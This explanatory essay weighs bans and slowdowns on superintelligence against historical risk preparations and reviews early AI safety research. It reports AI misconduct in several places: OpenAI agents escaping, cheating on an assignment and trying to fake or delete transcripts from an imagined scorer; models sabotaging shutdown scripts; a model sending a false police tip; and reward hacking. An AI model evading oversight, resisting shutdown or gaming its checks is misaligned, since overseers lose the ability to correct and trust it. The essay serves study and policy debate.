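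A low failure rate in tests may not mean that a model is safe. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming warned that models are getting better at recognising tests, so observed misbehaviour will fall towards zero whether or not the underlying problem has gone. Understanding what happens inside a model would be better evidence because it depends less on how the model behaves when tested.

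Daniel Kokotajlo gave a clearer test, which is whether people will catch an AI that has schemed against its developer and taken over its data centre before another AI does so successfully. He did not expect them to, but said that if such failures happened repeatedly, people would have several chances to learn how to control systems that powerful. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a step towards such a failure. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents were involved and that they tried to hide their cheating, while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Barak can point out that people caught the agents long before they could do anything fatal, while his critics can reply that the agents cooperated and tried to conceal their cheating. But the agents were looking for the answers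 to an assignment, not for power, so the incident is weak evidence of what a system would do with a real chance to take over.

Predictions would distinguish between the two views better than incidents do. A developer could choose a safety method using one model, publicly predict how often the next model will fail, and then check. A long run of accurate predictions across large jumps in ability would support Barak's view that lessons carry over, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky and Soares. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment than the model before it, which counts as one surprise but cannot establish a trend.

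### What supporters ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organised a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* gives the text, in which signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute has recorded more than 71,000 signatures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64% of respondents agreed with the position and 5% supported the status quo.

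The first condition puts the burden of proof on the builders. But scientists can agree and be wrong, as they would have been about the aliens' delivery in the centuries when everyone trusted Newton. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They doubt that a realistic regulator could have recognized that the answer was still no, so they put little hope in an international body that decides when it is safe to go ahead, and would rather everyone backed off.

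Their colleagues at MIRI have nevertheless drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using current AI. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the plan concerns how each would check on the other. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

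Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, with no condition for lifting it, and a separate pause on other advanced AI that would end once a new federal agency had set safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also lists prison terms of up to 20 years, the dissolution of companies that break the rules, and a policy of seeking similar bans abroad.

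The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. It covers any system that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. A literal reading might include some systems already on sale. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

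### A permanent ban or a long delay

If people can learn to make superintelligence safe only by studying one, they can't finish the safety work first, and a ban that lasts until the work is finished would be permanent. Some supporters of such a ban would accept that. Others reply that people can learn enough without the finished system, or that they need much more time.

Theory is the first possibility, and the ignition report shows that it can work. Engineers have also built space probes that succeeded on the first attempt, in conditions nobody could fully reproduce on Earth. In both cases, the people doing the work understood the relevant forces very well. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack anything like that understanding, so theory answers the objection in principle but is of little help yet.

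Researchers can also develop and test the missing theory on precursor systems, which are weaker systems that resemble the one they worry about. A ban on superintelligence leaves many of these available, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also stop developers from making more capable ones. This would keep the world away from the danger, while also depriving researchers of the systems they would learn most from. That loss is greater if lessons carry over well from one generation of systems to the next.

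The remaining reply is to wait much longer. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he considered none of the difficulties he listed impossible for human scientists who had a hundred years. He said people lack the textbook from the future with the simple methods that really work. As an example, he gave a small component of neural networks. Most researchers used a complicated, fragile version of it for decades before a much simpler one replaced it. The example shows why time helps, but it also supports learning by building, because researchers had networks on which to try both versions.

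If an international treaty to delay a technology has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 40% chance of lasting 30 years and about a 5% chance of lasting a hundred. When it collapses, the race to build it resumes, perhaps with better chips and worse relations between the countries. A delay therefore does the most good if people use it for safety research from the start and don't count on it lasting the full term.

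### Slowing down instead of stopping

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed a middle course in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Larsen told Axios that development would be spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*).

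In *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, each country declares its AI chips, and everyone stops training new models while the governments negotiate. Training then resumes under shared rules. Companies must reveal their algorithms and research and give outsiders access to their models, though they keep the weights private. If somebody starts pursuing a dangerous approach, the others can see it and press for a ban. As models become safer, people use them to speed up alignment research, and they hand over control to AI systems only when they are certain those systems are aligned.

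To discourage cheating, each side would put its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each government would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could take them. This is meant to prevent the sudden race that could follow a broken treaty, but it works only if both governments would destroy some of their most valuable property in a crisis.

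Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a slowdown, which they call Plan A, over a full stop, which they call Plan S. They say people should prefer the stop if they expect the deal to hold and think stronger AI would add little to safety research, or would add more danger than help. They recommend the slowdown to people who expect the deal to break and think researchers can safely learn a lot from stronger systems. They favour the slowdown themselves because they think a full stop could plausibly collapse within about a decade, but they are unsure. The versions of Plan S they like best also end, after several years of planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would instead pause only briefly, after AGI exists.

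A slower pace makes Barak's hopes more realistic, because it gives people time to notice a failure, understand it and change the next model. But the first premise still applies. The plan's main concern is a harmful AI design that passes every safeguard, and nobody would discover that it was harmful until the system had enough power to act on its aims.

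## What earlier technologies show about preparing in advance

Scientists and officials have prepared for several technologies that frightened them, with mixed results. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson explains much of the difference by treating the two halves of the dilemma of control as separate conditions. *Knowledge* means understanding what the risks are, which activities affect them and how harm occurs. *Control* means having the technical skill, legal authority and political support to act on them. Collingridge expected people to lose control of a technology as they gained knowledge of it. Parson finds that both conditions vary from case to case, and that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

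### Risks that people have managed well

People cope best when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A new engine still emits gases that chemists know how to measure, so officials can limit the gases without understanding the engine. Even then, the rules usually come late. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they required anyone to cut their emissions. Parson counts this as a success because the rules did catch up, but he adds that regulating late works only if the environment can tolerate the delay and nothing collapses suddenly in the meantime.

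Nuclear power and airlines are harder to understand, because nobody can foresee every way such complicated systems might fail. But they are much easier to control, because a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. Engineers can therefore build precautions into the machinery and the daily routine. If three safety systems each fail once in a hundred times, and fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million times.

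To show how well this has worked, Parson compares nuclear power with coal. About 35 people died soon after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and he uses a United Nations estimate of about 4,000 later cancer deaths. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. He concludes that the United States could replace its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors, have three such disasters a year and still save thousands of lives. The 2010 figure gives a saving of only about 1,100 lives, and there is no saving if Chernobyl caused 10,000 deaths, as an earlier United Nations estimate suggested. But no country has had anything like three Chernobyls a year, so his broader point holds.

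Parson's last group of successes involves dangers that arise in research itself. His three examples are early genetic engineering, experiments that made deadly flu viruses spread more easily, and particle colliders that a few experts feared might destroy the Earth. Knowledge was very poor in all three cases, because the experiments disturbed nature in ways nobody had tried before. Control was unusually strong, because governments paid for most of the work and the researchers knew one another.

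He is cautious about calling these successes. When he wrote, the flu experiments were still on hold in the United States, while the genetic engineering and the colliders had gone ahead without disaster. He concedes that the safety reviews may have been little more than a ritual, and that each decision to proceed may have meant taking a dangerous step and "simply being lucky". If each of the two had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of both turning out well would still have been 81%, so two good outcomes are very weak evidence that the reviews were any good.

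### Risks that have proved harder

Parson concludes that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. For decades people thought that CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were harmless. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorine from these gases could destroy the ozone layer. By then a large industry depended on them, and sincere scientific doubts became mixed up with the doubts of people who had something to sell. Some industrial chemicals have surprised regulators twice. In the 1960s Rachel Carson publicised how they build up in animals' fat. In the 1990s Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that much smaller amounts could interfere with hormones, a danger that someone who had prepared thoroughly for the first would still have missed.

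Some harms depend mainly on how people respond. When cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper, so people drive more and lose up to a third of the saving. An engineer could not have predicted this by examining the engine. Parson expects the same difficulty with anything that has many possible uses, such as smartphones or the genetic enhancement of children. Rules then have to govern behaviour instead of equipment. Behaviour is harder to monitor, and rules about it are more likely to interfere with people's freedom.

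The remaining difficulty is that some technologies are hard to define. Parson's examples include artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and cloning. People use one name for a collection of very different activities, then argue about whether the whole collection is dangerous. Laws based on that name tend to restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning. A chatbot giving bad medical advice and an agent escaping from a test environment are both AI problems, but the first calls for medical testing and the second for computer security. People may therefore be ready for some AI problems and not for others.

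### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. The obvious next step was to put the combination into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and give people cancer, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms, so many laboratories could now do this kind of work.

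*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere in July 1974 to stop two kinds of experiment. One made bacteria resistant to drugs that their species could not already resist. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy. The committee could not force anyone to comply, but everyone did. Seven months later, scientists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers, officials and journalists present, to decide whether the work could resume.

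Scientists decided that recombinant DNA research could go ahead under strict rules. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009) describes the two kinds of barrier they chose. Physical containment meant special laboratories, procedures and training. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stricter the barriers had to be, and scientists were not to do the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the research, made the rules a condition of its grants.

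Nobody at Asilomar knew whether the altered bacteria were dangerous. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that they and the other organisers had few data to go on. But the scientists did know that to do harm, the bacteria would have to survive, get out of the laboratory and infect somebody, as ordinary germs do. So they could design barriers without first knowing how great the risk was.

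By 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. Researchers also found that species exchange DNA in nature, which made the experiments look much less strange. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the rules included a procedure for changing them as scientists gained experience. The institutes used this procedure to relax the rules within a few years, and high-school pupils now do some of the experiments. The scientists had guessed wrong about the danger, but they could correct the mistake easily, which is what Collingridge wanted from decisions made in ignorance.

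It is unclear whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists believed. She also uses an example to show that the value of precautions depends on the size of the harm. If organisms escape about once a month and precautions halve the chance of an outbreak, they prevent half the illness when the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but they delay the end of civilisation by only about a month when a single outbreak would destroy it.

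The people making the rules also had mixed motives, since they wanted to continue their research and keep politicians from regulating it. Several noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. On the last evening, a law professor explained who might be liable for injuries, and his talk frightened many of them into agreeing on recommendations the next day. Grace could not tell whether the same group would have shut down a large part of its field if the evidence of danger had been worrying but inconclusive.

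The conference organisers also deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, partly for lack of time and partly because they thought it was too early to discuss such distant uses. Lewis thinks they were right, since a wider debate might never have settled the question of laboratory safety. But genetically modified food and embryo research later caused far more public conflict than escaped bacteria did. According to *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, much of the thinking that came out of Asilomar equated safety with containment. That did not help with crops and microbes that people intend to release.

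The organisers of Asilomar, which is often cited as a model of foresight, did not start early. Grace looked for signs that anyone there had tried to deal with risks fifteen or more years away, and found almost none. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that they had spent little time on dangers even five years off, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods. Asilomar therefore supports waiting for a technology to take concrete form, provided that researchers will stop once it does. Some groundwork did help, though none of it was about recombinant DNA. An earlier meeting at Asilomar had covered the risks of tumour viruses, and several organisers already knew people who worked on the ethics of genetics, so the right people were already worried.

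Many researchers had come to the field from other sciences and handled microbes carelessly. The rules made them learn basic laboratory safety. This protected them from ordinary germs too, so it was useful whether or not the danger was real.

### The quarantine against lunar microbes

NASA prepared for germs from the Moon without knowing whether there were any. According to the Deccan Herald, scientists at a 1964 National Academy of Sciences conference on the subject agreed that a quarantine was necessary but would probably fail, because people could not reliably contain microbes. They hoped to slow the microbes down until somebody found a treatment. NASA then built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to isolate the astronauts, their spacecraft and the rocks. Degroot (2023), an environmental historian at Georgetown University, puts the cost of the whole effort at well over $100 million.

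The laboratory had two conflicting jobs. Geologists wanted higher air pressure inside the building, to push air out and keep earthly dirt off the rocks. Biologists wanted lower pressure, so that air would flow in and lunar microbes would not escape. The biologists got the lower pressure, but they lost a more important argument about the capsule. Engineers feared that the astronauts would suffocate if it stayed sealed, so NASA let it vent on the way down and had the crew open the hatch at sea. Any microbes on board could have reached the Pacific before the laboratory could contain them.

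In a rehearsal in March 1969, four months before the landing, containment also failed in every research room of the laboratory. Inspectors found cracked glove boxes (the sealed cabinets in which staff handled samples) and sterilising machines that leaked or flooded. In the weeks after Apollo 11 returned, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to go into quarantine. The emergency plans for a fire or a medical crisis involved breaking isolation, so an astronaut made seriously ill by a lunar germ might have carried it straight to a hospital.

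The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) concludes that the Apollo quarantine failed. If the rocks had carried deadly microbes, the microbes would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific and Houston. Degroot writes that the protocol looked successful "only because it was not needed". He found that NASA knew about many of the faults but still assured the public that it could protect the planet.

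One cause was lack of time. In July 1964 the plans for a lunar laboratory still included no quarantine. NASA spent two years on planning and considered quarantine only in the second. It then spent a year on construction and two more on hiring and training. The National Research Council reports wide agreement that this was too little time. Degroot, quoted by IFLScience, says that tests had shown serious problems with the sterilising machines for almost a year, and that NASA still did not have time to fix them. President Kennedy had promised a landing before the end of the decade, so the safety work had to fit that deadline.

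More time would not have solved every problem. Many of the laboratory's scientists were sure that the Moon was sterile and resented the inconvenience. They also saw little point in being strict in Houston when the capsule had already been opened in the Pacific, and many breaches went unreported. In 1965 a NASA official had written that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination, whatever the effect on the mission's weight, cost or schedule, but four years later the agency put the schedule and the safety of its crew first.

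The scientific work in the same building went fairly well. NASA had already chosen and funded the researchers who would study the rocks, and they had time to set up their equipment and practise. They could rehearse properly because machines that analyse rocks from Earth also work on lunar ones. The biologists could rehearse only with germs from Earth and had to guess how a lunar one might behave. The rehearsals still exposed the leaks, and those faults would have mattered whatever the microbe was like. NASA knew enough to see that the quarantine would fail, but it did not give anyone the authority to delay the mission until the quarantine worked.

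The journey home is still a problem. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a recent proposal to put a containment laboratory on the Moon, so that scientists could examine samples before they reached Earth.

### Guidelines for machines that did not arrive

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described *assemblers*, tiny machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. People feared that if one escaped and kept copying itself, its descendants might consume everything alive, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, helped bring together a dozen people for a weekend in Monterey, California, to write safety rules. The institute published the first public version of the rules in June 2000 (Foresight Institute,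 *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, 2000).

The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* gave detailed rules for a technology that nobody knew how to build. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Designers could ensure this by making the machines depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on broadcast instructions that an operator could switch off. Another rule was meant to stop the machines from evolving. Each replicator would carry its building plan in encrypted form, so that one copying error would scramble the whole plan and leave the machine unable to build anything. A living cell, by contrast, often survives a small mutation and passes it on.

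The guidelines cite the rules on recombinant DNA as proof that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective". That is a poor precedent, because Berg and his colleagues wrote their rules for experiments they could already do. Lewis makes the same objection. In 2009 he thought self-replicating machines were still decades away, and that no research in the next decade would depend on rules for containing them.

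According to Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026), the machines Drexler envisioned are still far from reality forty years after his book, though researchers have recently found a way to place carbon atoms with extreme precision.

The larger problem is that the guidelines concentrated on the wrong danger. Lewis says that by 1988 people who had thought about accidental grey goo already considered it a distraction. During the 1990s researchers worked out that a factory full of specialised molecular machines would be far more efficient than a swarm of assemblers, and its machines would not need to be able to operate outside it. In 2004 Drexler and a co-author wrote that people could avoid all risk of accidental runaway replication. They were more worried about cheap weapons and sudden shifts of economic and political power. Yet in 2006 a commentator complained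 that nearly half of the guidelines still concerned replication.

By then the guidelines had begun to change. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) explains that manufacturers would not need self-replicating machines. It also adds a danger from products that companies were already selling, carbon nanotubes and other very small particles, which people might inhale or absorb through the skin and which might pass from the blood into the brain. These materials have little in common with assemblers except the name "nanotechnology", and Open Philanthropy defines the two separately. Treating them as one technology is the confusion that Parson expects when technologies are loosely defined.

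Writing the guidelines early wasted little, because it took few resources. Some of the thinking was also useful. It helped establish that people could design molecular factories without replicators, which would be worth knowing if anyone ever built such a factory. But that insight came from studying how the machines might work, and it made many of the earlier rules unnecessary. A government that had turned the 2000 version into law would have spent years enforcing rules against the wrong danger. Lewis suggested a better use of the time, which was to regulate existing nanomaterials well and so build the habits and institutions that people would need later.

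### Codes that a quantum computer could break

Cryptographers knew how a quantum computer could break common codes long before anyone could build one capable of it. When a browser connects to a bank, the two agree on a secret key using a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could solve this problem quickly. No such computer is known to exist, but anyone can read the proof and see which codes would fail.

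The defence is *post-quantum cryptography*, codes that run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose such codes and attack one another's proposals. It received 82 entries and published its first three finished standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's proof.

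The attacks were an essential part of the work. In 2022 one candidate, SIKE, had just reached the fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Mathematicians had studied it for more than a decade. The defenders still had a great deal to learn, but they could learn it without a quantum computer. NASA's biologists had no lunar microbes to test their barriers against, whereas a cryptographer can attack a new code as soon as somebody publishes it. Nobody has proved that the codes NIST chose are secure, and a new method might still break one.

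Spies can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until they have a machine that can read them, so the harm can start before the machine arrives. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the consequence in a simple form. People are in trouble if:

years the secrets must last + years the migration takes > years until the computer arrives

Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for 10 years, its migration from old codes to new ones will take 8 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old codes is 15 years away. Since 10 + 8 is 3 more than 15, the hospital should have started 3 years ago. A record that it sends under the old code in year 8, just before the migration ends, has to stay secret until year 18, but a spy who copied it can read it in year 15. The calculation is the same as for the latest safe start, except that the life of the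 secret is added to the lead time.

The hospital can still avoid most of the harm by moving its most sensitive systems to the new codes within five years, even though the full migration will be late. A record sent today needs protection only until year 10, so it is safe. Records sent after year 5 are at risk because they must stay secret beyond year 15. The hospital cannot, however, protect a record it has already sent that must stay secret for 30 years. It has nearly the full 15 years to replace its digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, because a forger usually needs the quantum computer at the moment of the forgery.

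Governments have set dates for the switch. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed to discourage the most common versions of the vulnerable codes after 2030 and to disallow all of them after 2035. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave organisations until 2028 to find out what they needed to change, until 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. By Mosca's sum, an organisation that finishes in 2035 and must keep its secrets for ten years is safe only if the computer does not arrive before 2045.

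Engineers have fairly quickly replaced the methods computers use to agree on keys, the part of encryption that matters most for stored messages. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum methods for this step. A few companies make most browsers and servers, so they could switch many people over with a software update. Digital signatures had hardly begun to change. Old equipment is even slower to switch because somebody has to find it, and some of it cannot run the new methods.

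The expected arrival date has also moved. In 2019 the Google researcher Craig Gidney and a colleague estimated that a quantum computer would need about 20 million qubits, its basic units, to break a widely used form of encryption. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million. Nobody had to redesign the defences, because the new estimate changed only how soon the danger might come. Preparation based on how a harm works can still be effective when the forecast of its timing is badly wrong, so long as people have left enough time to put it in place.

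### Whether people knew how the harm would happen

The four cases differ most in whether people knew beforehand how the harm would happen. Cryptographers knew from Shor's proof exactly which codes would fail, and they wrote standards that fit the danger. The scientists at Asilomar did not know whether their bacteria were harmful, but they understood infection and chose barriers that would have given at least some protection. NASA's advisers reasoned from diseases on Earth about an organism nobody had seen. The nanotechnology guidelines covered an imagined machine and an imagined accident, and much of their content no longer applied within a few years.

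Understanding the mechanism was not enough, though. NASA knew that its laboratory leaked and that its capsule would be opened at sea, and it flew anyway. On a larger scale, Parson points out that scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, yet emissions remain hard to control because powerful interests oppose limits. People who know how harm will occur can prepare the right defence, but whether they build it in time depends on how long the work takes and who can insist on it.

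Such knowledge is also easier to recognise afterwards. In 1999 the people who wrote the guidelines would probably have said they knew how nanotechnology might go wrong. They had a vivid story, but nobody had built a replicator, measured one or proved how one would behave. Shor had a proof, and the physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air had well-tested laws to calculate with. A reasonable test is therefore whether anyone can demonstrate the mechanism with a proof, a measurement or an existing system. For AI, people would have to apply this test to each danger separately. Developers can already demonstrate how a model gets round a restriction, but nobody can yet show how a superintelligent system would behave.

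Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and nobody picked them at random. Historians and campaigners write about dramatic preparations and seldom record precautions that worked so well that nothing happened. AI Impacts has collected other early efforts, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's patent on the nuclear chain reaction. He foresaw its use in explosives by 1934, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret. His case fits the pattern, because he had the mechanism broadly right about eleven years before the first bomb. But AI Impacts chose its cases because they resembled work on AI risk, so they can't show how often early preparation succeeds.

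A more serious limit is that none of the four preparations has yet faced the danger it was meant for. The altered bacteria turned out to be harmless, the Moon had no microbes, and nobody has yet built an assembler or the quantum computer. We can judge whether people prepared sensibly given what they knew, and we can see that NASA's defences would have failed, but none of the four cases shows that preparing in advance prevented a disaster.

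## How much early AI safety research proved useful

Some AI safety research is now old enough that we can judge how useful it was. By the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers had worked on the safety of advanced AI for more than a decade, mostly without knowing that the first widely used systems would be language models. Their work could have helped by producing methods that developers later used, describing problems that later appeared, or training people who were then ready to deal with those problems.

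### MIRI's idealised agents

Researchers at MIRI started earliest and tried to assume as little as possible about how engineers would build advanced AI. They studied an idealised agent, a system with an explicit goal that predicts the likely results of each action and takes the one that best serves the goal. They hoped that any sufficiently capable system would behave roughly like this, whatever its design.

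In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build an AI agent that lets people switch it off. If the agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for being switched off first, it does better by disabling the switch. Its designers could also give it 10 points for being switched off, which would leave it indifferent between the two. But then it would have no reason to maintain the switch, so if the switch broke and the agent would lose even one point by fixing it, the agent would leave it broken. If the designers raised the reward for shutdown to 12 points, the agent would try to get people to switch it off. Soares and his colleagues found no arrangement that avoided every problem of this kind.

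The problem has since appeared in real systems. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow it. The mathematics has been much less useful. Developers don't write a language model's goal as a score they can adjust. The model learns its habits from huge amounts of text and from later training, and its developers usually can't locate a habit in the network. Another MIRI result, *Logical Induction* (2016), shows how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, but the procedure is far too slow for practical use.

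In December 2020 MIRI announced that a newer and mostly unpublished line of its research had largely failed, and in January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI intended its mathematics for superintelligence, which nobody has built, so the theory could still prove useful. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method later used to train ChatGPT, now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case current methods fail. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he puts the backup's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

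### Problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberately left superintelligence aside. They thought that discussions of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise, and they wanted problems that researchers could run experiments on straight away. They had in mind the systems of their day, especially *reinforcement learning* agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and they expected other kinds of AI to have similar faults. They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans an office:

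- *Side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- *Scalable oversight*: nobody has time to check everything the robot does, so it has to behave well with little supervision.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot should try new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
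- *Distributional shift*: a habit that is safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Reward hacking has become the most important of the five problems. A designer usually has to reward something measurable that tends to accompany the real aim, such as how much bleach a cleaning robot uses. An agent can then raise the measurement without serving the aim, for instance by pouring bleach down the drain. It may also tamper with whatever measures its reward. Amodei and colleagues thought this especially worrying when a person judges the agent, because the agent could gain by coercing that person. They expected such failures to become more common as agents grew more capable.

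The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 behaved much like this. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts, although no such scorer existed, and extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

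Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, centres his case for slowing down on the same fault. In three lectures in Toronto that November, he argued that developers are training models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He would put the chance at about even if everyone built AI as quickly and easily as possible, though he stresses that any such number is subjective. He thinks the July escape followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. However, the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

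*Concrete Problems* described reward hacking correctly in 2016, but researchers still had no solution ten years later. Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible remedies, including isolating the agent in a closed environment and planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose an agent willing to cheat. They warned that isolation would not stop every fault and that a capable agent might see through a trip wire. Developers now use versions of both remedies and have run into both limits. Amodei and colleagues did not anticipate that learning to cheat at harmless tasks could lead a model to misbehave in other ways. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites research in which this happened with language models.

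Nobody can list everything a robot should avoid breaking, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on side effects. The simplest version penalizes any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but a robot trained that way would also try to stop people from changing anything. Companies mostly give models written instructions instead, and those can't list every harmful action either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip, for example, its instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

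### Learning from human preferences

*Concrete Problems* suggested that a system could learn to predict a person's judgement and then train on the prediction, and proposed Atari games as a first test. A year later two of its co-authors helped to run that test. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems for tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write a rule for it, such as scrambling an egg. Their method repeats three steps:

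1. The agent acts, and the computer selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip in each pair is better.
3. A second network, the *reward predictor*, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains to earn the reward it predicts.

The predictor gives each clip a score and turns a pair of scores into a probability:

chance that the person prefers A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

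The predictor works on the same principle as chess ratings. If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, it gives about a 73% chance that the person will choose A. If people keep choosing B, training raises B's score relative to A's.

People with no expertise taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing its attempts for about an hour, although nobody knew how to write a reward function for a backflip. In the games and robot tasks tested, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

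Christiano and colleagues published these experiments in June 2017, the same month that Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The experiments did not involve chatbots, but the method requires only two pieces of behaviour and somebody to choose between them, so developers could replace the clips with written answers. Under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method became a key part of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

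RLHF also depends on people being able to tell which behaviour is better. This is easy for a backflip, but few people can do it for a long proof or a week of an agent's programming, and a model trained on their judgement may learn to produce work that only looks good. Christiano's method became standard within about five years, but he is now looking for a replacement because, as he told BetaKit, RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point.

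### Understanding a network from the inside

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, which its behaviour may not reveal. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, was among those who began with networks that recognise images. They assumed that these networks contain parts people can understand, and that the same would be true of much larger models. The most ambitious hoped to reverse-engineer a whole network, as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a compiled program. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who thought this might even help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

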